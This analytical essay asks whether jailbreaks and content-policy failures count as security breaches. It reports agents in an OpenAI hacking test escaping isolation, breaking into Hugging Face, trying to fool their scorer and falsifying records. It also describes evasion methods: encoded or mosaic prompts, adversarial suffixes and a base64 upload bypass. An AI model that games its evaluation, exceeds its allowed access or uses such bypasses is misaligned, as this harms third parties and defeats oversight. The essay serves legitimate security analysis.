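A hostile person who uses a working product has not breached its security unless they have also violated a security policy. Suppose a fraudster uses a word processor to write fake invoices. The fraudster is hostile and the victims lose money, but nobody would report a vulnerability in the word processor. It worked as it does for every customer, it exposed nobody's data, and its supplier has nothing to repair. The fraudster may also have broken the supplier's terms of use, but that would ordinarily be a legal matter.

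This is a problem for Lin and colleagues' classification, which treats preventing "intentional misuse for generating disinformation or malicious code" as part of security. If users first have to get past a safeguard, they may be attacking that safeguard. But suppose a developer never trained a model to refuse, and a user asks it for disinformation. The user's intentions are just as bad, but as with the word processor, it's hard to identify any attack on the model's "data, algorithms, or operations", which the researchers' definition requires.

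Intent is also hard to establish, since the user in Jailbreak could be a criminal or just curious. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which people send adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into offensive posts in 2016.

An adversary's involvement can still affect who is liable. Qi and colleagues describe AI liability in the United States as murky, but suggest that a company with no safeguards could be liable for harm its model causes. If the company followed best practice and users deliberately bypassed its safeguards, their actions might break the causal link between the company and the harm. Companies may therefore have some incentive to describe a failure as an attack.

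### The break-in at Hugging Face

Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all people or groups of people: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's systems without any person directing them to.

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, described an intrusion into part of the company's production systems by an "attacker" running autonomous AI agents. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not yet know which model was involved.

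The agents belonged to OpenAI, which announced on 21 July that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, and called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). In the test, ExploitGym, agents must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

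OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got round these restrictions and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network.

No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, describes "dangerous actions that no human directed" and traces much of the activity to tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

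METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI stresses attempts to cheat by looking up solutions, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. On both accounts, the agents carried out the attack to get a passing score.

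It is unclear whether this counts as hostility. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, METR later found that agents had joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task, and that some had worked on ways to falsify their own records. Others declined to take part, including one that described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". A student who breaks into a school to see tomorrow's exam paper has still broken in, even if they wish the school no harm.

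For Hugging Face, this was a security incident on any account that starts from a security policy, because outsiders had reached private data without permission. When the company published its disclosure, it did not yet know who was responsible, but it had already closed the flaws that let the outsiders in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Learning later that nobody had ordered the attack gave it no reason to undo these repairs.

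Lin and colleagues' definitions fit this case less well, because OpenAI did not intend an attack and the paper lists misaligned objectives as a safety problem. Their example of Alice and Bob suggests a better way to treat it. Unlike noise on the line, Eve computes a new checksum, because she is looking for a change that Bob won't notice. The agents similarly searched for weaknesses, shared what they found and tried something else when an attempt failed. A defence designed only for random faults would have been little use against them, whatever their motives.

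The important feature of an adversary may therefore be that it searches for a way through, usually out of malice. In its technical report, OpenAI similarly advised organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, and warned that groups of agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration. A company with a public folder at an obscure address should probably worry about that folder more than it used to.

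For OpenAI, the incident was also a failure of model behaviour. In its technical report, it draws separate lessons for security and for alignment, the work of getting a model to do what its developers intend. Hugging Face could close a particular route into its systems and check that it was closed. OpenAI also strengthened the barriers around its tests. The results are less definite for its alignment work, which includes training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions.

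In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. Safety engineers usually measure progress by this kind of drop in how often a behaviour occurs, but we cannot infer from it what would happen if an adversary deliberately tried to provoke the behaviour.

Hugging Face's investigation also showed how poorly a safeguard can distinguish hostile users from others. The company's staff were defending a system, but when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and looked much like an attacker's. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers.

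### What institutions mean by security

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

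Kyle's examples seem to have more to do with the severity of the harm and the state's traditional responsibility for defence and crime than with hostile actors. He used "security" to mean more than protection from such actors, since he also wanted the institute to consider risks that come "from the models themselves". The institute's first grant programme, announced in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, covered human oversight and control of highly capable systems as well as misuse. He also meant more than breaches of computer systems, since a fraudster can use a model much as they would use a word processor.

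Readers could easily take the word more narrowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the institute's new purpose as countering "AI cyber threats", which leaves out much of Kyle's list.

According to Meyer (2025), the institute originally focused partly on social risks, including misinformation and bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported experts' fears that it was turning from safety towards national security. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. AI Now argued that using advanced models for military purposes also carries risks to national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own.

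The government replied that the new name made an existing focus clearer. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle added in his letter that other government programmes were dealing with bias. Lin and colleagues argue more generally that precise terms make it easier for funders and regulators to match their money and rules to particular risks.

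A body with limited staff has to leave some things out, and it helps to be open about what they are. But a problem can also be missed because neither label clearly covers it. Qi and colleagues give the example of medical devices in the United States, where regulators already had safety rules but had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. The label "security" could be too narrow in the same way that "safety" was there. A case like Wrong dose fits none of the examples in Kyle's letter, and he did not say who would handle misinformation. The new name seems helpful to the extent that another body has taken on the work the institute dropped.

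Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have appropriate levels of three properties: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults, while cybersecurity means resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. In a high-risk system, Wrong dose would most naturally raise a question of accuracy, and Email would raise a question of cybersecurity. Jailbreak is less clear, because the user is authorised to use the chatbot.

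The article also lists the AI-specific vulnerabilities that developers should address where appropriate. These include attacks that corrupt training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The list ends with "model flaws", which is odd because a flaw can exist without an attack. A broad reading of the term could make a model's tendency to state falsehoods a cybersecurity issue. A narrower reading, covering only flaws an attacker could exploit, seems more likely, since the same paragraph begins with unauthorised third parties and the article deals with accuracy separately.

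## Rules about meaning: whether a content policy can serve as a security policy

A computer can easily check an access rule such as "Ann may read file F". When a program tries to open the file, the operating system already has the account, the file's name and the operation, and it compares them with a stored list of permissions. The check doesn't depend on what the file is about, why Ann wants it or what she will do with it.

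Most rules in a content policy depend on what a text means. To apply the rule "do not help an attacker", someone has to interpret the request, guess its purpose and estimate how much the answer would add to what the reader already knows. A short program that tests a server for a known flaw is a routine check when the server's owner runs it, but the same program may be the first step of a break-in when a stranger runs it.

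The CVE Program's definition leaves open what makes a rule a *security* policy. One possible answer is that a computer must be able to enforce the rule. This would include access rules and probably exclude most content rules, but it would also exclude some rules that security specialists have long considered part of their field.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) deals with mechanisms that monitor a program as it runs and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. For Schneider, a security policy can be almost any rule that makes some executions (the sequences of steps in a program's runs) unacceptable, so a content policy easily qualifies.

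Schneider then shows that a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

1. Each execution complies or fails to comply on its own, without any comparison with other executions that might have happened.
2. Once an execution has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put this right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind "safety properties", in a technical sense unrelated to the contrast between safety and security.

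Access rules meet all three conditions. The violation occurs when an account without permission tries to open the file, and the monitor can stop it then. Another of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, once it has, block every attempt to send. In the Email case, this rule would have kept the owner's files from the stranger, but it would also have stopped the assistant from forwarding a document at its owner's request. Schneider warns that such a rule works only if somebody has identified every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

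Two familiar kinds of security policy, information flow and availability, fail the conditions. Information flow policies restrict what people can infer about a secret from a system's behaviour. Suppose a clinic's website tells a visitor that Tuesday is unavailable. Whether this reveals that a certain patient has an appointment depends on what the site would have displayed if the patient had none, which a single execution doesn't show. Availability fails if it means that nobody waits forever, because at any given moment the service might still arrive. A monitor can't enforce even a ten-second limit, because stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing.

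Schneider still regards both of these as security policies, so a content policy may be one too, even though a monitor can't enforce it.

A rule such as "do not output working attack code" might seem to meet the three conditions, because a violation happens within one execution, is irreversible, and has occurred by the time the model produces the last token of the code. To enforce the rule, a monitor also needs a test for recognising attack code. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) adopts a further condition from later work, that a computer must be able to carry out the test on any finite stretch of an execution. It also distinguishes two reasons why a mechanism may fail: it may lack access to the relevant events, or it may lack the computing power to draw the right conclusion from them.

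Content policies have both problems. The user's purpose is usually not in the execution, so even a very good classifier can't tell a criminal from a researcher who sends the same words. The text of a piece of code may contain all the information needed to determine what it does when run, but working that out can be difficult or impossible.

### Disguised and divided answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably enforce rules about meaning. They define "censorship" as any method a provider uses to keep a model's inputs or outputs within a permitted set. Censorship is semantic if the permitted set depends on what a text means, and syntactic if it depends only on the text's form, such as whether a certain word appears.

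The argument about computer code starts with a provider that wants to permit or forbid programs according to what they do when they run. Some programs behave acceptably and others don't. Rice's 1953 theorem shows that for any division of this kind, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can classify every program correctly. So no filter can correctly identify all malicious programs.

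Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real ones. They cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice, especially when the programs' writers are trying to avoid detection.

They give a separate argument for outputs of limited length, based on disguise. A user might ask a model to shift every letter of its answer three places along the alphabet, so that "attack" becomes "dwwdfn". The user can reverse the shift, so the disguised answer is as useful as the original. The proof generalises this:

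1. If an answer is forbidden, then a disguised version is also forbidden when the recipient knows how to reverse the disguise.
2. The model can apply any disguise that the user describes.
3. The provider doesn't know which disguises the user can reverse.
4. Suppose the provider permits some outputs and forbids others. For any permitted output, there is some disguise that would turn a forbidden text into exactly that output.
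5. The user may know how to reverse that disguise, so the provider must forbid this output too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted output.

It follows that the provider must permit everything or forbid everything.

The argument is weakest where it infers what the provider must forbid from what the user might know. By this standard, a censor reading prisoners' letters would have to stop every letter, since any sentence might be a prearranged signal. This is a good argument that the censor can't guarantee stopping every signal, but the censor may still catch some.

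The disguise also has to be practical. Someone who wanted a cake recipe to stand for a particular piece of attack code would normally need the attack code already. Encryption avoids this problem, and Glukhov and colleagues describe how a user and a model could agree on a secret key. But encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a provider could block, although this would hinder people with a legitimate use for it.

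The provider could also look for the disguise in the user's instructions. Glukhov and colleagues reply that these instructions can be programs too, so Rice's theorem applies again. They concede that their strict result doesn't cover methods that examine the request and the answer together, or that examine the model's internal workings.

Their third argument, which they call mosaic prompting, doesn't depend on disguising requests. A user who knows how to assemble a forbidden output can ask for its parts in separate conversations. Their example is a program that steals what people type. The user requests an email asking someone to download an attachment, then a function that records keystrokes in a file, and then a function that emails a file to a remote server. Each part has ordinary uses, though a cautious provider might refuse to supply the keystroke recorder. The user then combines the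 parts, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time never processes the complete program.

In the extreme case, a filter permits only two outputs, "yes" and "no". A user can still get a forbidden text by asking the model to convert it into ones and zeros and then asking for each digit in turn, with "yes" meaning one. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions. As with information flow, the violation is in the relation between many outputs, so checking each output separately can't find it.

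Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that mosaic prompting has limits. The user must already know how the parts fit together, and the parts must contain something new. For example, every forbidden text is made of letters, but a user learns nothing from a model that supplies the alphabet. Mosaic prompting is probably most useful to people with some expertise who need help with the labour more than the idea.

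A provider could avoid most of these problems by restricting the model to a short list of fill-in-the-blank sentences that people had checked in advance. But the model would then be little more than a lookup table, and few people would pay for it.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat censorship as a security problem, worrying less about perfecting filters and more about access controls, such as allowing a tool to act only on instructions from sufficiently trusted parties. This is good advice for a system with tools and private files, but it is less helpful for Jailbreak, where the text itself is forbidden and the user is entitled to use the chatbot.

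### Vassilev's proof about finite guardrails

A more recent and more widely publicized paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), extends a famous theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to AI. IEEE Security & Privacy published it in May 2026, and NIST, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, announced it the next month as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails here include filters, classifiers and any other means of enforcing a policy on prompts.

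Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev uses a version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The proof takes these steps:

1. A policy forbids some prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces another forbidden prompt.
2. A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof.
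3. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". For any n this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, since there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.
4. Now write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some x, and then outputs x.
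5. The search program can be short. If n is a million, writing n down takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000.
6. If the search ever succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

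Vassilev infers from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The inference doesn't seem to follow. The checker can't prove how long a program must be to output a given prompt, but a guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and a simple search for the word identifies all of them, even though the checker can't prove how long a program each one requires.

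The search program has to go through the forbidden prompts, so the proof appears to assume that a program can identify them, which is close to what the conclusion denies. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is also finite and impossible to evade, so the claim holds only if the system must remain useful. The theorem doesn't include that requirement.

Vassilev gives another version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. In this version, the statement about program length might be false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in that case because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but a checker that rejects a false statement is working correctly.

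Vassilev's conclusion may still be true. The paper's informal argument, which rests on the ambiguity of language, is stronger than its proof. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history or academic cryptography, or a request for instructions, and the context may not make clear which. There are also many ways to rephrase a request. These are good reasons to expect jailbreaks to continue, but they are not a mathematical proof that they will.

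The practical advice doesn't depend on the proof either. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, regularly updating guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In NIST's announcement, he describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

### Undecidable problems in ordinary software security

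Even if the impossibility arguments were sound, they would not show that content policies fall outside security. Rice's theorem also applies to conventional software, and nobody concludes that software security is impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a security newsletter issue, takes Vassilev's proof at face value but observes that the industry long ago accepted that software would always have vulnerabilities and built systems to find, rank and repair them.

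Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do this, but a monitor can still enforce the policy by stopping a program just before it writes there.

A mechanism can also enforce a stricter policy that is easier to check, which Hamlen and colleagues call a conservative approximation. No algorithm can tell which programs eventually finish, but a computer can test whether a program finishes within 100 steps and reject it if it doesn't. This rejects many programs that would have finished later.

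Finally, a mechanism can change the program so that a violation can't occur. Suppose an administrator wants to hide a file's existence from a program. The mechanism can easily remove the file from the directory listing the program receives, which avoids the very hard problem of determining whether the program would behave differently if it knew about the file.

These methods don't all work equally well for content policies. Waiting works for the boot sector because a forbidden write is unmistakable when it happens. In Jailbreak, the harm happens later on another computer, where the chatbot's provider has no monitor, and nothing in the chatbot's text shows what it is for. Hiding a file works if the provider knows which file to hide, but the ability to write attack code overlaps heavily with the ability to write and repair ordinary code. Conservative approximation can still be used for content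 policies, and it is roughly what providers do.

### The word "purple"

A filter can fail because its rule is badly defined or because nobody can enforce the rule. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tried to separate these causes by choosing an unambiguous rule: an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple", capitalized or not. Any failure would then be a failure of enforcement.

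The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word "purple", and set aside 285 of them for testing. Without a defence, three small models built on Meta's Llama family avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without. After the more effective of two training methods, all three models avoided it on every test question.

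They then attacked the trained models with a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a question. With these strings, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. After further training on examples of such strings, the models always avoided the word when tested on new strings of the same kind. But when the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, the rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. The extra training did make the attack require more computation. For one model, the string grew from 100 tokens to 300, and the search from 500 steps to 2,300.

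Defences that examine or alter the question did little better. One used a second model to paraphrase each question, which removed the strange strings. The researchers got round it by telling the paraphraser to repeat the string exactly. Another defence rejected questions that looked statistically unlike normal text. They defeated it by putting five copies of an ordinary passage about a trip to the grocery store before the question.

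The reliable defence was to search the output for "purple" and reject any answer that contained it. This enforces the rule perfectly because the filter and the definition are the same. But a user could still ask for the word with each letter shifted three places and receive "sxusoh". That answer doesn't break the rule as Kim and colleagues defined it, so if the real aim was to keep the user from learning the word, the definition was wrong.

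Kim and colleagues also tested definitions in real use. They took the trained classifier that one language model safety benchmark used to identify harmful outputs, and used it to filter one model's answers to an ordinary reading-comprehension test. It rejected 64.3% of the answers. They suggest that researchers have neglected definitions, and that improving them may matter more than improving enforcement.

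The models in this experiment were small and are now old, and the attackers had full access to their internal workings, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. More recent evidence is mixed. Vassilev cites a large public competition from 2025 in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes stronger defences for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, including classifiers that check both requests and outputs. Amazon researchers reported a bypass, which led to a brief suspension of the model under US export controls. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

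At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic is assessing its own product, although it reports that US government testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. It also considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Enforcement seems to have improved a good deal since the "purple" experiment but remains incomplete. The problem of definition is harder to measure.

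### Anthropic's four categories of cyber request

In a later post on Fable 5, Anthropic gives an unusually detailed definition, dividing cybersecurity requests into four categories and listing the activities that belong in each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block for now, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
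| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs, studying malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

"Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence. In penetration testing, for instance, testers try to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does.

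The categories sort requests by more than topic. Anthropic describes prohibited uses as those that offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, and accepts that defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says legitimate and harmful cases differ by context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

This is much closer to an access rule. Anthropic could keep a list of approved testers, and a program could check an account against the list without interpreting the prompt. Anthropic already limits access to Claude Mythos 5 in a similar way, having released it only to a small number of trusted partners. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. An outsider who used a partner's stolen password to reach Mythos 5 would have breached security in the ordinary sense.

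Even if Anthropic knows who a user is, it may not know whether the request is authorized. A professional tester might have a contract to attack one company's servers and then ask for help attacking another's. To catch this, Anthropic would have to know what the contract permits and who owns the servers. A program could check both if someone supplied reliable records, but the prompt doesn't contain them.

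Part of the policy also depends on other companies' products. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while allowing it to find many of those they can. If a competitor releases a better model, a request could therefore move from high-risk to low-risk dual use even though the request, the answer and Anthropic's rule stay the same, whereas an access list changes only when somebody edits it.

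A content policy can include rules that a computer can enforce exactly, particularly those about who may use which model. The other rules depend on judgements about meaning and consequences, so the provider has to choose which errors to risk.

### The safety margin and the cost of rare events

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Widening the margin has the same effect as lowering a classifier's threshold.

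The safety margin is a conservative approximation, like the 100-step test, and has the same drawback. Schneider pointed out that a monitor can enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, but that the stricter one may also forbid acceptable executions; the strictest policy forbids every execution.

The margin also makes it less clear what counts as a violation. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests within the margin, since these are very unlikely to be harmful. The user has bypassed a control but obtained nothing it was meant to withhold. Conventional security also has overbroad rules. If an administrator closes a whole folder to protect one secret file, a stranger who opens a harmless file in that folder has still broken the access rule. But the administrator meant to keep strangers out of the folder, whereas Anthropic says it would prefer to allow many of the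 requests in its margin.

False alarms are a particular problem when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | **10,098** | **989,902** | **1,000,000** |

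Only 99 of the 10,098 blocked requests are harmful, or about one in 102. These numbers are invented, but any classifier with similar error rates would have this problem when harmful requests are this rare. For even half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

This makes a block weak evidence against the user. A provider that closed the account behind every blocked request would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. Staff review would help, but reviewers would have to read about 100 blocked requests to find a harmful one, and some would remain ambiguous even to an expert.

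The single harmful request that gets through may also matter more than it appears to in the table, because an attacker can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. The true chance could be higher or lower because real attempts are not independent. The attacker may learn from each failure, and a provider might notice a user who triggers 99 blocks in a row.

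A provider that adopts such a classifier knows it will miss some harmful requests, so a single miss is poor evidence that the classifier is defective. By contrast, if a stranger read file F even once, that would be good evidence of a fault in the access rule, its settings or the software that enforces it.

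## Jailbreaks: whether the user has breached anything

Someone who thinks that a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability can argue for it in a few lines:

1. The developer has a policy on what the model may produce.
2. A control, such as safety training or a classifier, enforces that policy.
3. An adversary deliberately defeats the control.
4. Harm can follow.
5. Therefore, the adversary has exploited a vulnerability.

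This argument is better than one that relies on bad intentions alone. A fraudster who writes fake invoices in a word processor defeats no control, so the argument doesn't imply that the word processor is vulnerable. It also doesn't require a programming mistake, which helps because nobody can specify what a flawless language model would do with every prompt.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true in Jailbreak, since the content policy forbids working attack code. It is less clear that the policy is a *security* policy. Schneider's definition would include it, but is so broad that it would probably also include a rule requiring a chatbot to answer in French.

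The second premise is only roughly true. Safety training and classifiers make forbidden answers less likely, and developers expect some to get through. They still count as controls, as do locks that a skilled burglar can pick, but these expected failures make it harder to tell when somebody has defeated one. A model's answers involve chance, so a user might send the same request 100 times and get the code once. That seems closer to guessing a password on the first try than to breaking in.

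Dullien handled lucky guesses by writing his policy as a probability, and a developer could do the same. Suppose a plain request gets a forbidden answer 1% of the time, and a reworded version gets one 60% of the time. The rewording works far more often than luck would explain, so whoever found it has a way around the control. The user in Jailbreak may have learned what works through repeated attempts, or one attempt may simply have been lucky.

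The third premise holds in Jailbreak because the user saw a refusal and kept going. The user's motives don't matter if an adversary is just someone who looks for a way past a safeguard.

Harm can also follow, but only if somebody runs the code against a third party. The CVE Program requires a security impact, and its closest example is an increase in an attacker's access. The user gets something the developer meant to withhold, but it's a stretch to call this access, because the user's account can open the same files and use the same functions as before.

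Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a mail provider forbids fraudulent messages and runs a filter to catch them. A fraudster words a message to get past the filter, and a reader loses money. This satisfies every premise, yet under the CVE Program's rules, getting past an imperfect filter is normally not a vulnerability. That rule is about whether a vulnerability exists at all. The CVE Program has separate rules on which vulnerabilities should get identifiers, including the one that leaves out a company's internal payroll program.

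A defender of the argument could reply that the CVE Program is wrong about filters, or could add a premise that distinguishes a chatbot's safeguards from a mail filter. The premise might be that the safeguards protect a security boundary, which is a line between parties with different permissions. Microsoft cited the lack of such a boundary when it rejected a set of reports about its own assistant.

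### Russell's findings about Copilot

John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, published four findings about Microsoft Copilot that he considered vulnerabilities but Microsoft did not. BleepingComputer, a security news site, covered the disagreement on 6 January 2026 under the headline "Are Copilot prompt injection flaws vulnerabilities or AI limits?" Mynavi News summarised the article for Japanese readers.

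According to TecnetOne, a security consultancy, Russell reported direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed Copilot's system prompt. He also reported ways to bypass its file upload limits and to run commands in its isolated Linux environment.

The upload finding drew the most attention. Copilot refuses certain types of file, but Russell converted a restricted file to base64, a standard way of writing any file as letters, digits and a few symbols, and uploaded the result as plain text. He could then reconstruct the file inside the session and have Copilot analyse it. Microsoft had a rule and a control, and Russell deliberately got round the control. The harm is harder to identify, since the file was his and ended up in his own session.

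Microsoft told BleepingComputer that it had assessed the reports against its published criteria and found them out of scope. As Mynavi News translates the statement, possible grounds include that nobody has crossed a security boundary, that the effects are limited to the finder's own environment, and that the report reveals only low-privilege information. These grounds are general, but the second presumably covers the uploaded file and the commands, which affected Russell's own session, and the third presumably covers the system prompt.

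Russell answered that Claude rejected the same inputs that Copilot accepted, so Microsoft couldn't blame a limitation shared by all language models. This is decent evidence that Microsoft could have checked Copilot's inputs more carefully. It doesn't show that anyone crossed a boundary, because a strict product and a lax one can both keep their users' data separate. Claude might also have accepted slightly different inputs.

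Mynavi News also describes researchers with views in between, including some who saw the problem as simply poor input checking. They accepted that this was a vulnerability but thought it inappropriate to demand fixes for individual examples. That seems reasonable for the uploads, since a user who can't use base64 could try another encoding. TecnetOne cites OWASP's view that exposing the system prompt is not a vulnerability in itself, but becomes a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or the application relies on it to enforce security. An attacker can often work out the prompt's rules anyway by seeing which requests the assistant refuses.

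Microsoft's answer was consistent with the terms of its reward programme for AI bugs. In December 2025, Microsoft listed prompt injections that "only affect the attacker", or whose output only the attacker sees, among the issues that typically earn no reward. By May 2026, it had changed the wording to cover injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Jailbreaks fit both versions. However, the list includes both out-of-scope and low-severity issues, so an issue's inclusion is weak evidence that it isn't a vulnerability.

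Microsoft has not always dismissed problems that stay in the finder's own environment. Researchers at Eye Security obtained root access to Copilot's container, and although they reported that this gained them "absolutely nothing", Microsoft fixed the flaw as a moderate-severity vulnerability. Microsoft may have treated this case differently because root access is a clearly defined permission that ordinary users aren't supposed to have.

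The boundary test is useful because an engineer can apply it without interpreting a text or guessing what the user will do next. It also separates Jailbreak from Email, and from cases such as the Copilot flaw in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, where a web page could plant instructions in another user's stored memory.

But the test doesn't account for harm to people who don't use the system. If a chatbot explained how to make a biological weapon, only the person who asked would see the answer, so the test would give the same result as it does for a rude joke. This could mean that the test is too narrow, or that some very serious failures of AI products are not security failures. The second conclusion seems odd only if "security" is supposed to cover everything serious.

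### Whether the user could have got the text elsewhere

In *Jailbreaking*, an article for the security company Blue41, Van hamme objects that jailbreaks often gain the user very little, because search engines, textbooks and online communities already offer most of the same information. Attackers can also more easily download a capable open model with its refusals already removed, so they don't have to argue with a chatbot or worry about a provider's filters.

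Van hamme describes this as temporary and expects the risks to grow as models become more capable and act more independently. The objection was probably stronger for earlier models. Anthropic's decision to give only a few partners access to Mythos 5 suggests it thinks some of that model's help is hard to get elsewhere, although a company may overestimate its own product. The objection is also weaker for custom text, such as a phishing email written for one particular accountant, because textbooks don't contain it.

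One reply is that whether the information is already available elsewhere affects how much a jailbreak matters, but not whether the user has breached anything. A stranger who downloads the records in Open storage has breached the company's security even if a thief published the same records a year earlier.

This reply is only partly convincing. The company owes its customers privacy regardless of what others have published. A rule against attack code exists to prevent harm, not to meet an obligation to a customer. If the same code is on the first page of a web search, the rule prevents very little harm, and breaking it causes very little. Capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow, therefore matters more here than in Open storage. Even so, it seems better suited to measuring severity than to deciding whether a vulnerability exists,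 because the answer would otherwise change whenever another company released a model.

### Copy protection and locked phones

A guarded server protects its owner and customers from outsiders. In Jailbreak, the developer is trying to protect outsiders from its customer.

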